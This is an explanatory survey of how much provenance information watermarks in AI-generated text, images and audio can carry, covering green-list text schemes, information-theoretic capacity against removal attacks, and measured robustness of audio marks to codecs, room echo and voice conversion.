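# How Much Provenance Information AI Outputs Can Carry Against Deliberate Removal

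## What a hidden mark is and how its limits are measured

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in a piece of content that people do not notice but a program with the right secret can find. Papermakers have put marks in their sheets since the thirteenth century, and film and music companies later hid digital ones in recordings to trace copies. Developers of generative AI use watermarks to recognise text, images and recordings that their models produced, and sometimes to tell which customer asked for them. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that interest has grown mainly because programs that look for natural traces of machine writing become less reliable as models improve. These programs' reported error rates typically stay above one in a thousand, and OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier because it was inaccurate.

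A hidden mark sits in the words, pixels or sound samples themselves. Attached metadata, such as the provenance records that the industry coalition C2PA standardises, sits in a separate field that copying can leave behind. A hidden mark also differs from a stored log of outputs because its detector needs only the content and a secret. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log takes a great deal of storage, can expose private conversations and cannot cover open models.

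The designer of a deliberate mark can calculate its error rates in advance. But the mark can only use the choices that the content leaves open, and people who want to hide where the content came from will edit it. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can be used to study how much of the signal can survive those edits.

### Three parties and four aims

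The marker is the system that generates the content and uses a secret key to mark it. The carrier is the marked output. The attacker changes the content to try to remove the mark. The detector applies the key to the final content and judges whether the mark is present. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes private schemes, where detection needs the secret key, from public ones, where anyone can run the detector.

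Marks also differ in how much they convey. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, uses the standard terms "zero-bit" for a mark that indicates only that a model made the content and "multi-bit" for one that also holds a message, such as the model's name. This message is called the payload.

A designer wants a hidden mark that leaves the content as good as it would have been without it, carries a large enough payload for its purpose, and survives changes to the content. The detector should also almost never flag unmarked content. These aims conflict. A stronger mark is easier to detect but alters the content more. A stricter detector wrongly flags less unmarked content but misses more marked content, and a longer payload leaves less signal to protect each bit. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes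 these trade-offs with four measurable quantities: the false-alarm probability, the detection error, the distortion of the model's output distribution, and the payload per token. Its model contains no attacker, so the mark's ability to survive changes has to be measured separately.

### Counting green words

A scheme for text shows how all this works in practice. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, out of a vocabulary that often holds 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, step in between the scores and the draw. In the secret-key version of their method:

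1. A function turns the preceding token and the key into a number that looks random.
2. That number determines a split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. This tips the choice towards green when many words would do equally well. But after "Barack", "Obama" scores so far above the other tokens that the increase makes hardly any difference. An earlier, strict version of the scheme forbids red tokens altogether. It gives a very strong mark but would block "Obama" whenever the name was on the red list.

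The detector does not need the model. It rebuilds the lists from the text and the key and counts the green tokens. Somebody who writes without knowing the lists will land on green about a fraction γ of the time, so the detector asks how far the count G, out of T tokens, lies above γT. It measures the distance in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a 200-token text with γ = ½, chance alone gives 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A detector that flags a text only when z exceeds 4 needs at least 129 green tokens, which an unmarked text reaches about three times in 100,000. Marked passages from a small language model, OPT-1.3B, averaged 159.5 green tokens, or z ≈ 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of roughly 500 of them. With a weaker bias toward green tokens (δ = 1), it caught only 77%. Most of the misses were predictable text. One marked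 passage about the Bee Gees had a z of 12.7, while a sports report in which the model repeated a player's quotation almost exactly as in the human original had a z of −1.1.

At a false-positive rate of three in 100,000, a platform that checked ten million human texts would wrongly flag about 300. The true rate may be higher, because the calculation relies on the bell curve, which only approximates the true distribution of counts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score can produce more false positives than expected. For example, Kirchenbauer and colleagues present a 36-token text with 28 green tokens, where chance would give 9, and put the probability of this at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. An exact binomial calculation gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still tiny but nearly 800 times as large. Repetition can also inflate the count of green tokens when a human author keeps using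 a pair of words that happens to score green, so the detector should count each pair only once.

### Measuring room, distance and knowledge

The sports report escaped detection because the model had almost no choice about what to write. Entropy is the measure of that choice. If an outcome has probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average surprise. Four equally likely next tokens give 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits, although the list of options is just as long. (Many papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.)

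The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log₂(p/q) over draws from the first distribution, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second distributions give to the drawn outcome. In the example above, marked tokens are green about 80% of the time and unmarked ones 50%, so the divergence is 0.28 bits per token. If the tokens are independent and the miss rate stays fixed, the best test on a long text can halve its false-positive rate with roughly every 3.6 extra tokens.

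KL divergence also measures damage, because it is the distance between the model's marked output and its natural output. A larger divergence can make the mark easier to detect but lower the quality of the output, which partly explains the conflict between quality and detection. Some schemes reduce this conflict by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys.

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a text came from one of four equally likely users, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the text narrows the field to two equally likely users, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between user and text is 1 bit. How much an output reveals also depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose the marker compares a payload bit with a secret random bit and puts a 0 in the output if they match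 or a 1 if they differ. An outsider sees a fair coin toss and learns nothing about the payload, but a detector with the secret bit can recover the payload exactly. The analysis by He and colleagues requires that neither the output alone nor the secret alone reveal anything about the message.

Bits also measure how much information it takes to identify a user. One bit answers one yes-or-no question and can halve a list of suspects. Naming one of N equally likely users therefore takes log₂ N bits, which is about 10 for a thousand users, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) uses a result called Fano's inequality to turn limits on information into limits on error. If the content yields I bits about the user, the probability of naming the wrong one is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N. With a billion users and 15 recoverable bits,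 half of what is needed, any method will be wrong at least 46% of the time.

### What editing can take away

In information theory, a channel is anything between a sender and a receiver that may alter the signal at random. For a watermark, the channel is whatever happens to the content between marking and detection, from image compression to deliberate rewriting. A channel's capacity is the largest number of bits per symbol it can carry with an error rate as close to zero as desired, given long enough messages and good enough coding.

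Imagine that the mark is a string of zeros and ones and that editing flips each of them with a probability of 10%. Nine in ten arrive intact, but the capacity is only 0.53 bits per symbol, because the detector does not know which ones are wrong and has to spend some of the signal finding out. A 30-bit user number would then need at least 57 symbols or so, and more with any real code of that length. At a flip rate of 50% the capacity is zero: the received string has nothing to do with the original. (Real edits also delete and insert words, which shifts everything after them and makes the sums harder.)

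If a second round of editing flips symbols at the same rate, the two rounds together leave 18% of the symbols flipped, and the capacity falls to 0.32 bits. No later step can raise it again, because of the data-processing inequality. If the edited version depends only on the original output and on chance, it cannot contain more information about the message than that output did. The same limit applies to anything the detector computes from the edited version, so a better detector can only use more of the information that remains. Li and colleagues apply this rule to the generation step. The user's identity affects the text only through the key, during generation, so no later step can recover identity information that the sampler failed to put in then.

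The one way around this is to give the detector something besides the edited content, such as a stored copy of the original. But then the information comes from the store, and the detector uses the mark to look it up.

### Proving that a limit is a limit

A claim such as "the capacity is 0.53 bits" needs two proofs. The converse shows that no possible scheme can exceed that value, and the achievability proof shows that some scheme reaches it or comes arbitrarily close. The converse alone gives only an upper bound, which could be well above the true limit, while a construction alone gives only a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, their shared value is the capacity.

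He and colleagues obtain such a match for marks in generated sequences. Their general formula covers any output distribution. In a simple case, the mark must leave the model's probabilities unchanged and the model chooses among K equally likely outputs. With m possible messages and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the smallest achievable error is 1 − αK/m, or zero once K reaches m/α. For a billion users and one false alarm in a million, K has to be about 2⁵⁰, so the output needs about 50 bits of entropy, 30 to identify the user and 20 to keep false alarms within the permitted rate. With 40 bits, the best possible scheme fails 99.9% of the time.

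That is a floor for unedited content, and by the data-processing inequality, editing can only raise it. But a scheme that reaches the floor on unedited text may fail when someone changes a few words.

### Accident, routine and intent

How much redundancy a mark needs to survive editing depends on who edits the content and what they know. Much of the damage is accidental, as when a website recompresses a picture or a newspaper quotes half of a passage. Because nobody is trying to remove the mark in these cases, the designer can measure the usual damage and add enough redundancy to cover it.

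An attacker with a fixed method wants to remove the mark but applies the same tool every time, such as one particular paraphrasing program. The channel is harsher but still fixed, so the designer can run the program, see what it does and adjust.

An adaptive attacker knows how the marking works, though not the key, and uses that knowledge to choose which changes to make. The designer has to commit to a marking method before the attacker chooses, so the mark must withstand the most damaging changes that leave the content usable. A good score against a list of standard edits is therefore weak evidence that the mark will survive deliberate removal.

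An editor who knows the green lists can weaken the mark more with the same number of changes. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green under the strict rule, and an editor changes 200 of them. An editor who knows nothing about the lists creates about 200 red tokens, which leaves z near 19. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compare this with an editor who knows the lists completely. Since each token also determines the list for the next one, that editor's 200 changes can produce up to 400 red tokens and lower z to 6.3, about a third of the uninformed editor's result. The detector still catches the text, but an informed editor who replaces about a quarter of the tokens can defeat it. An adaptive attacker starts without the key, and so begins nearer the uninformed editor, but can close the gap by studying enough marked text to work out part of the lists.

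All these calculations assume that the attacker will change only a limited number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones by whether such a limit can be assumed. A weak watermark has to survive a specified set of changes, including at least plain copying. A strong one has to survive any changes made by an attacker with limited computing power, unless they significantly reduce the quality of the content.

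## The contest between marking and removal in sound and images

Around 2000, theorists studying marks in recordings and pictures defined a numerical measure of reduced quality. A digital recording is a list of samples, and a digital picture is a list of pixel values. The host is the list before marking. The marker may change the host by at most D1, and the attacker may then change the marked version by at most D2. Both limits apply to the average squared change per sample or pixel value, so shifting every tenth sample by 10 units and leaving the others alone requires a limit of at least 10.

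O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, treated marking and removal as a game in which one side tries to get as much information through as possible and the other side tries to stop it. The capacity is the value of this game, meaning the number of payload bits per sample that the marker can guarantee against the best attack within D2. Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, calculated it exactly for one kind of host. Their rules are:

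1. The designers publish the marking and detection methods, and the marker and detector share a secret random key.
2. The marker hides one of 2^(nR) equally likely messages in a host of n samples, so R is the number of payload bits per sample.
3. The attacker, who knows the methods but not the key, the host or the message, alters the marked signal.
4. The detector uses the key to decide which message the altered signal carries.

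The capacity is the highest R for which the chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the attacker does within the limit. A blind detector has only the altered signal and the key, while an informed detector also has the original host. (Many papers call these two cases "public" and "private" watermarking, although the detector needs a secret key in both.)

### Hiding a message in a signal the sender can see

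To a blind detector, the host is interference, and it is usually far stronger than the mark. One of the oldest methods, spread-spectrum marking, adds a faint noise-like pattern without regard to the host. Eggers, Bäuml and Girod (2002), in *Digital Watermarking facing Attacks by Amplitude Scaling and Additive White Noise*, give its capacity when the attacker simply adds random noise. If σ² is the host's power, meaning its average squared value, a blind detector can recover at most

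½ log₂(1 + D1/(σ² + D2))

bits per sample. With a host 1,000 times as strong as the mark and an attacker who adds as much noise as the marker added signal, this comes to about 0.0007 bits. An informed detector could subtract the host and recover half a bit, nearly 700 times as much.

The marker can see the host before choosing what to add, but spread-spectrum marking doesn't use this knowledge. Keshet, Steinberg and Merhav, in *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information*, explain why it is useful with the example of a computer memory that has defective cells. Suppose there are two cells, and one is stuck at a value that the writer can look up but the reader cannot. The writer stores a 0 as either 00 or 11, and a 1 as either 01 or 10. Whichever cell is stuck, one pattern in each pair matches the stuck value. The reader can then recover the bit by checking whether the two cells agree,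 without knowing which one is stuck.

In 1980 Gelfand and Pinsker found the capacity of channels with this kind of known interference. Their method is called binning. The sender and receiver share a long list of codewords, sorted into bins, with one bin for each message. To send a message, the sender searches its bin for a codeword that fits the interference. If S is the interference, V the codeword and Y the received signal, the capacity is the largest value the sender can achieve for

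I(V; Y) − I(V; S)

where I stands for mutual information. Over n samples, the receiver can tell apart about 2^(nI(V;Y)) codewords. Each bin needs about 2^(nI(V;S)) of them, or it will probably contain none that fits. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of bins, and therefore of messages.

Costa applied this in 1983 to interference and noise that both follow a bell curve. The sender adds a signal W of power D1 to the interference S, and the channel adds noise Z of power D2, so the receiver gets Y = S + W + Z. Costa chose codewords of the form V = W + αS, with α = D1/(D1 + D2). If one subtracts αY from V, the interference cancels and leaves W − α(W + Z). As Cohen and Lapidoth show in a short version of the proof, this remainder is also independent of Y. The receiver is therefore exactly as uncertain about the codeword as if S had never existed, and the capacity is

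½ log₂(1 + D1/D2)

which is what an informed receiver would get. Costa called this "writing on dirty paper". A writer who can see the dirt loses nothing, even if the reader cannot tell dirt from ink. For a watermark, the host is the dirt.

This code needs more codewords than any computer could store or search. In the example above, where 100 samples can carry 50 bits, the constants that Cohen and Lapidoth give imply about 2⁴⁴⁹ codewords, in 2⁵⁰ bins of about 2³⁹⁹ each. Eggers and colleagues instead use two interleaved grids of values, one for 0 and one for 1. The key shifts the grids by a secret amount at each sample. The marker moves the sample part of the way to the nearest point on the right grid, and the detector checks which grid the received value is closer to. When the marker also spreads each bit over several samples, this scheme reaches at least 40% of the ideal capacity against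 noise and changes of volume. In their comparison, spread-spectrum marking did better only when the noise was more than about 30 times as strong as the mark, a level at which the noise was as strong as the host.

The designer has to guess how much noise the attacker will add, because how far to move each sample when marking it depends on that amount. Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2005) write that almost all data-hiding techniques of the time assumed a fixed attacker strategy.

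File size can also limit the payload. In *On Joint Information Embedding and Lossy Compression*, Maor and Merhav (2004) studied a marker whose output must compress to a given number of bits per sample. Against a fixed random attack, the payload cannot exceed either the Gelfand–Pinsker limit or the number of bits left in the file after those that describe the host.

### Replacing noise with an opponent

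*Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) extended Gelfand and Pinsker's theory to an attacker who chooses the channel. The marker chooses the marking method that maximizes I(V; Y) − I(V; S), knowing that the attacker will then choose the change that minimizes it.

The attacker's task is a problem in rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe a signal within a given amount of error. Compressing a song into a small file is much the same task. Because the mark is information in the signal, an attacker leaves the least room for it by keeping as little information as the distortion limit allows. Moulin and O'Sullivan found that many existing marking systems operated far below capacity.

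Cohen and Lapidoth describe the best attack on a Gaussian host, whose samples are independent and follow a bell curve. If the marked signal has power A, the attacker multiplies it by c = 1 − D2/A and adds noise of power cD2. The total squared change is exactly D2, the attacker's limit. A detector can undo the scaling by dividing by c, but this raises the noise power to D2/c, which is more than the D2 the attacker could have added without scaling.

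The exact capacity is the largest value that the marker can obtain, by choosing A, for

½ log₂(1 + B(1 − D2/A)/D2), where B = D1 − (A − σ² − D1)²/(4σ²)

B is the power of the part of the marker's change that is unrelated to the host, and only this part carries the message. The marker can use the rest of D1 to make the host louder or quieter. Making it louder helps up to a point, because the attacker then has to scale the signal down less. A can range from the larger of D2 and (σ − √D1)² to (σ + √D1)².

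In the extreme case where σ², D1 and D2 all equal 1, the best choice is A = 2.5, which gives B = 0.94 and a capacity of 0.32 bits per sample. If the attacker could only add noise, the capacity would be 0.5 bits.

In realistic cases the host is much stronger than both changes. Then D2/A is close to zero, the scaling hardly matters, and the capacity is close to Costa's ½ log₂(1 + D1/D2):

| Attacker's limit | Bits per sample | Bits in a million samples |
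|---|---|---|
| D2 = D1 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| D2 = 10 D1 | 0.069 | 69,000 |
| D2 = 100 D1 | 0.0072 | 7,200 |
| D2 = 1,000 D1 | 0.00072 | 720 |

The approximation is good even for moderately strong hosts. If the host has 1,000 times the power of the mark and D2 is 10 D1, the exact value is 0.068. A million samples is about 23 seconds of one channel of a CD, so these amounts are much larger than the payloads of deployed systems. Even in the last row, a second of sound would have room for a 30-bit user number, assuming that the host has far more than 1,000 times the mark's power and that the code works as well on short signals as the theory's codes do on endless ones.

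The table also shows that once D2 is well above D1, an attacker who accepts ten times as much damage cuts the capacity to about a tenth. The capacity reaches zero only if D2 is at least (σ + √D1)². D2 then allows the attacker to replace the whole signal with silence, even if the marker has used all of D1 to make it louder. With a host of power 1,000 and D1 = 1, this threshold is about 1,064, which is more than the power of the original recording.

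This result requires every file to stay within the limits. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that if the limits apply only on average, the capacity is zero for any positive D2. An attacker whose average budget is 1% of the marked signal's power can wipe one file in a hundred and leave the rest untouched. The error rate then stays near 1% however long the files are, while the definition of capacity requires it to approach zero. The capacity in this example is therefore zero even though 99% of the files keep their marks.

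### What the original adds, and which hosts are easy

Cohen and Lapidoth's capacity is the same whether or not the detector has the original, so having it may simplify detection but does not allow a larger payload. The original can also replace the key, because the marker and detector can draw their shared randomness from a part of the original that the marker then blanks out. Moulin and O'Sullivan found the same equality for Gaussian hosts and when both distortions are small, though it does not hold for every host. A company that keeps its unmarked originals therefore gains little payload.

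Gaussian hosts are the easiest to mark. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that their formula is an upper limit for a very broad class of hosts with the same power, and that Gaussian hosts reach it. This is because the marker hides the message in the host's unpredictability, and the Gaussian distribution is the most unpredictable one for a given power.

For other hosts, the formula can greatly overestimate the payload. Suppose every sample of the host is either +σ or −σ, roughly as in black print on a white page, and D1 and D2 are both a thousandth of the host's power. The formula gives half a bit per sample. But an attacker who knows what unmarked samples look like can round each marked sample to the nearer of the two values. Only a change of at least σ survives the rounding, and the marker's distortion limit allows such a change in only about one in a thousand samples. Against this attack, the payload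 is at most 0.011 bits per sample, about 40 times less than the formula gives, and a cleverer attack might lower it further.

### Who knows whose strategy

Moulin and O'Sullivan assumed that the attack is known when the detector runs. Topak, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues object in *On Security of Geometrically-Robust Data-Hiding* (2005) that this is rarely true in practice, since people who remove marks do not usually disclose their method.

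Somekh-Baruch and Merhav (2003), in *On the error exponent and capacity games of private watermarking systems*, dropped the assumption. Their attacker knows how the marker and detector work, but the marker and detector are designed without any information about the attack except its limit. The detector uses a universal rule, which needs no model of the attack. For each possible message, it measures how strongly the received signal depends on that message's codeword, whatever the form of the dependence, and picks the message with the strongest dependence.

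For informed detectors and hosts with a finite set of sample values, they derived a capacity formula that uses the statistics of only one sample at a time. They also found how fast the error rate shrinks as the signal gets longer, and proved that this speed is the same whether the worst attack or the best marking method is chosen first. Blind detection was harder, and their *On the capacity game of public watermarking systems* (2004) gives its capacity only as the limit of an infinite sequence of formulas, and only for codes whose codewords all use the available values in the same proportions.

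Cohen and Lapidoth prove that, for Gaussian hosts, a detector that does not know the attack can achieve capacity, and that knowing the attack would not increase it. The attacker's knowledge of the marking method and ability to move second do matter.

The order of moves can matter here because the marker's choice affects which attacks are allowed. In many other games between a sender and a jammer, the order makes no difference, because each side has one best strategy that works whatever the other does. Moulin and O'Sullivan's first answer for the Gaussian case, which they later revised, was too low because it fixed the power of the marked signal, A, at σ² + D1. In the example where σ², D1 and D2 are all 1, this gives A = 2 and a capacity of 0.29, and the best attack is to halve the signal and add noise of power 0.5. If the marker raises A to 2.5, the same attack causes a squared change of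 1.125, which is over the limit of 1. The attacker then has to use a milder attack, and the capacity rises to 0.32.

If an attacker adjusts the attack to the exact loudness of each file, the detector can work out that loudness from the result, and the marker can use it to send extra information. In Cohen and Lapidoth's proof, the attacker avoids this by sorting files into a fixed number of loudness classes and treating all files in a class alike. The attack then reveals only the class, which is a few bits however long the file is.

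It is also realistic to let the attacker move second, because a company cannot change the marks in files it has already released, while attackers can study the method for years. But the theory may be too favorable to the marker because it sets no limit on shared randomness. A company that marks millions of files with one short key gives attackers much more to learn from.

### What squared error gets wrong

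All these results depend on D2, and squared error is often a poor guide to what people notice. Halving a recording's volume produces an average squared error per sample equal to a quarter of the signal's power. If the host is 1,000 times as strong as the mark, that is about 250 times D1, yet few listeners would call the recording damaged. The mark also survives, because a detector that knows the scale factor can turn the volume back up, as Eggers and colleagues show.

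A delay is a harder case for the theory. In its Gaussian host, neighbouring samples are unrelated, so shifting the whole signal by one sample produces an average squared change of twice the signal's power. That is more than replacing the signal with silence would produce, and well past the point where the capacity reaches zero. Yet at CD quality the delay is 23 millionths of a second, which nobody could hear. Real music changes more smoothly and needs a longer delay for the same effect, but listeners cannot hear that either if it applies to the whole recording. A detector that checks only fixed sample positions will miss the mark. One that checks a thousand possible delays will find it, but it has a thousand chances of a false alarm instead of one and needs about 10 bits of extra evidence to offset them.

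So a zero in the formula means that at least one attack of that size destroys the mark, though many others that size may leave it readable. Overestimating the protection is more dangerous for the marker, because a guarantee against every attack up to D2 gives no protection from a numerically larger change that people do not mind, such as a slight rotation or stretch of a picture.

According to Topak and colleagues, a universal detector could in principle handle geometric changes, but the number of possible rotations, stretches and shifts makes this hard in practice. Most systems instead estimate the transformation, reverse it and then read the message. Designers make the estimate easier by adding a reference pattern or some other regular structure to the mark. This structure can also help an attacker by narrowing the search for the key.

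Eggers and colleagues defend squared error as meaningful for many kinds of data, especially in a weighted form, which can count errors more heavily where people are more sensitive to them. Engineers now usually report it alongside other measures. For example, *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) reports PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for each of its marks. PSNR is squared error on a logarithmic scale, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the original and marked images. But Cohen and Lapidoth's formula has no known equivalent for SSIM or LPIPS.

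The limit on the marker is just as questionable when the content comes from a generative model. D1 measures the distance from an original, and a newly generated picture need not have one, since the model could have produced countless others that suit the request equally well. Seed-based marking relies on this freedom. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, and the marker hides the message in the starting noise. The result may differ from the unmarked picture in every pixel, which would make D1 huge, and still be just as good.

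*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) gives a capacity of 1 − h₂(p) bits per symbol for marks of this kind, where p is the chance that editing flips a symbol and h₂(p) is the entropy of an event with that chance. This formula gives the 0.53 bits for a 10% flip rate in the previous section. It treats an edit to the picture as a certain level of noise in the recovered seed. The capacity applies to that level, but a deliberate attacker may be able to cause more noise.

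### Single files and shared meanings

Two papers from 2026 relax other parts of the classical theory. The capacities above hold for signals that grow without end, but a picture has a fixed number of pixels and an attacker alters it as a whole. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (Liu and Li, 2026) therefore bounds the chance of failure for a single use, with any kind of host and any specified class of attacks. Because an average limit on distortion makes little sense for one file, Liu and Li count it as a failure if the mark changes the host too much or the detector misreads the message.

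In one method, the marker and detector share a random list of candidate signals. The marker picks one by a fixed rule, using probabilities that suit the host signal and the message. The detector applies the same rule with probabilities that suit the altered signal. If both pick the same candidate, the detector recovers the message. The Poisson matching lemma limits the chance that they pick different candidates. If the detector gives the marker's choice r times as much probability as the marker did, that chance is at most 1/(1 + r), which is 1% for r = 99.

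Because the detector has to work without information about which attack was used, Liu and Li represent the permitted attacks by a finite list, chosen so that each permitted attack behaves almost exactly like one on the list. The guarantee weakens as the required list gets longer. For long signals and attacks that treat each sample separately, their bounds reproduce the classical results.

Liu and Li prove achievability bounds but give no matching converse for a single file, so the best possible scheme could do better by an unknown amount. The guarantee also covers only the class of attacks the designer specified, so it may not cover editing tools that appear later.

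In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, Huo and Xiang (2026) try to replace numerical distance with meaning. They sort symbols into classes of synonyms and set separate limits on how much the marker and the attacker may change the content's form and its meaning. The marker moves first, as in the classical game. The detector reads the message only from the sequence of meanings.

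An attacker who may not change any meanings can only swap synonyms, which leaves the mark intact. But a fixed random rule picks the synonyms, so the marker can send information only by changing meanings, and a marker who may not change any has a capacity of zero. The model is therefore a poor fit for the green-list method and others like it, which hide their signal largely in the choice between equally suitable words.

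Huo and Xiang conclude that hiding a message in meaning is not always better than hiding it in form. Grouping symbols into classes leaves fewer distinct values to carry the message. If neither side may change meanings more than the classical limits allow, semantic capacity never exceeds classical capacity.

Huo and Xiang's capacity result also applies only to attacks that treat every symbol independently and by the same rule, which excludes rewriting a whole sentence or rearranging a scene. The limits on change apply on average, so without this restriction an attacker could occasionally wipe a whole file, which Cohen and Lapidoth's result shows would reduce such a capacity to zero. The proofs also assign each symbol in advance to exactly one synonym class, although the meaning of a real word depends on its neighbours. For practical use, Huo and Xiang suggest measuring changes of meaning with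 the features that pretrained networks such as CLIP extract from images. Their theorems hold for any such measure, so they don't establish whether this one agrees with human judgement when an attacker is trying to exploit the difference.

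## What audio and image marks carry in practice

Working audio marks carry far fewer bits than the formula for a strong Gaussian host allows. *CRAW* (2026), a comparison of released systems, lists payloads of 10 bits for Timbre, 16 for AudioSeal, WavMark and WMCodec, and 20 for AWARE. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 models or customers, too few to identify one of a million users. At AudioSeal's 16,000 samples per second, the formula allows about 115 bits in a ten-second clip even if the attacker's squared change is 1,000 times the marker's.

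A few audio watermarks carry more bits. *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) lists 32 or 40 bits for SilentCipher, up to 128 for audiowmark and 512 for RobustDNN. But in the paper's tests, RobustDNN's 512 bits did not survive cutting or stretching the recording.

### A mark that two networks learn together

Nobody designed AudioSeal's code by hand. Its developers, at Meta, trained two neural networks together, one to add the mark and one to find it. Each round of training has four steps:

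1. The marking network takes a recording and a 16-bit message and produces a faint sound of the same length. Adding this sound to the recording gives the marked version.
2. The training program alters the marked version, for example by filtering it, changing its speed, adding noise or compressing it.
3. The detecting network estimates for every sample whether a mark is present, and guesses the bits of the message.
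4. The program measures the detector's mistakes and how audible the mark is, and adjusts both networks to reduce the two.

During training, the marking network learns to put its signal where those alterations do little damage. The trained networks take the place of a key. Because the detector scores each sample separately, it can also show which part of a recording carries the mark, such as one cloned sentence inside a real speech.

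Unlike the marker in the classical game, AudioSeal prepares only for the edits in its training, not for the worst attack within a limit.

### Codecs, rooms and borrowed voices

MP3 compression throws away detail that people can hardly hear, but what remains still follows the original waveform fairly closely. In a neural codec, by contrast, one network turns each short stretch of sound into a set of numbers, the codec replaces these with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, and a second network generates new sound from the entries. Özer, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking*, explain that this tends to damage marks because they usually sit in parts of the signal that listeners don't need, such as high-frequency detail and slight noise. At low bitrates the codec uses its few bits for words, pitch and tone, and drops the rest.

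*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) measured the effect on 1,000 recordings of read speech, with detectors set to flag 1% of unmarked recordings. The table gives the percentage of marked recordings that each detector caught. The last column shows results for a zero-bit mark that Juvela trained against two neural codecs, Mimi and SNAC.

| What happened to the recording | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's mark |
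|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 96.8 |
| MP3, 32 kilobits per second | 100 | 100 | 87.2 |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7 | 100 | 25.4 |
| DAC, 8 kilobits per second | 100 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| EnCodec, 12 kilobits per second | 99.2 | 2.5 | 97.9 |
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits per second | 62.7 | 0.5 | 97.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kilobits per second | 2.2 | 2.2 | 62.6 |
| NanoCodec, 1.89 kilobits per second | 0.9 | 0.4 | 77.2 |
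| Mimi, 1.1 kilobits per second | 1.3 | 0.2 | 83.6 |

The detector would also give a rate near 1% on unmarked speech, so in those cases the mark is useless even for yes-or-no detection.

The marks are lost because the codec cannot represent the kind of detail that holds them. File size alone doesn't explain the losses. WavMark survives DAC at 8 kilobits per second but not EnCodec at 12. At Mimi's rate, a ten-second clip still becomes a file of 11,000 bits, and a 16-bit message would take up very little of it.

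One remedy is to put the mark into something the codec keeps. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) added the message to EnCodec's internal numbers instead of to the waveform. The mark then withstood EnCodec substantially better, even when training had not included EnCodec compression. Juvela instead trained marks against codecs, and the choice of codec mattered a great deal. A mark trained only against EnCodec survived EnCodec 99.7% of the time but DAC only 6.8% of the time, and the detector found the mark in only 21% of unaltered recordings. Training against Mimi and SNAC together gave the broadest protection, but that mark did worse than AudioSeal against MP3 and echo, and the detector found it in only 21.9% of recordings after three neural codecs in a row.

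Wen and colleagues ran a wider test, rebuilding nine marking schemes and trying 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings on speech and singing. No scheme withstood every distortion. Changing the pitch brought the share of correctly recovered bits below 60% for all nine, compared with 50% for guessing, while the sound still scored well on an automatic quality measure. If errors fall at random, a 16-bit mark read at 60% accuracy carries less than half a bit of information.

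Changes in timing can also damage audio marks. Timbre and WavMark, which repeat their pattern along the recording, kept more than 80% of their bits after stretching or cutting, but most of the others did not. *CRAW* reports a much worse result for WavMark, which scored 0.014 out of 1 after a cut at the start of the recording. WavMark's detector has to search for the start of each one-second segment, so the results may differ because one team let it search more thoroughly. *NeuMark* (2026) also reports that speed changes are hard for every scheme it tested because they shift the mark's timing.

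Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and capturing it with a microphone adds echo, background noise and distortion from both devices. In Wen and colleagues' test, only WavMark and Timbre held up well at half a metre, and at 2.5 and 5 metres the accuracy of most schemes fell below 60%, close to guessing. This part of the study used only five recordings per scheme, so it shows a large effect but not a precise rate. It also suggests that simulated echo, which WavMark survived every time in Juvela's test, is milder than a real room.

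Voice conversion, which regenerates speech with the same words in a chosen voice, damaged the marks most. Özer and colleagues tested converting speech into the speaker's own voice. Before conversion, ordinary noise and compression left AudioSeal with 3.2% of its bits wrong. After conversion, all five schemes tested had between 49% and 54% of their bits wrong. The speech suffered little by automatic measures. A transcription program got 11.5% or 12% of the words wrong, depending on the converter, against 11.4% for the originals. The voices changed somewhat, with similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

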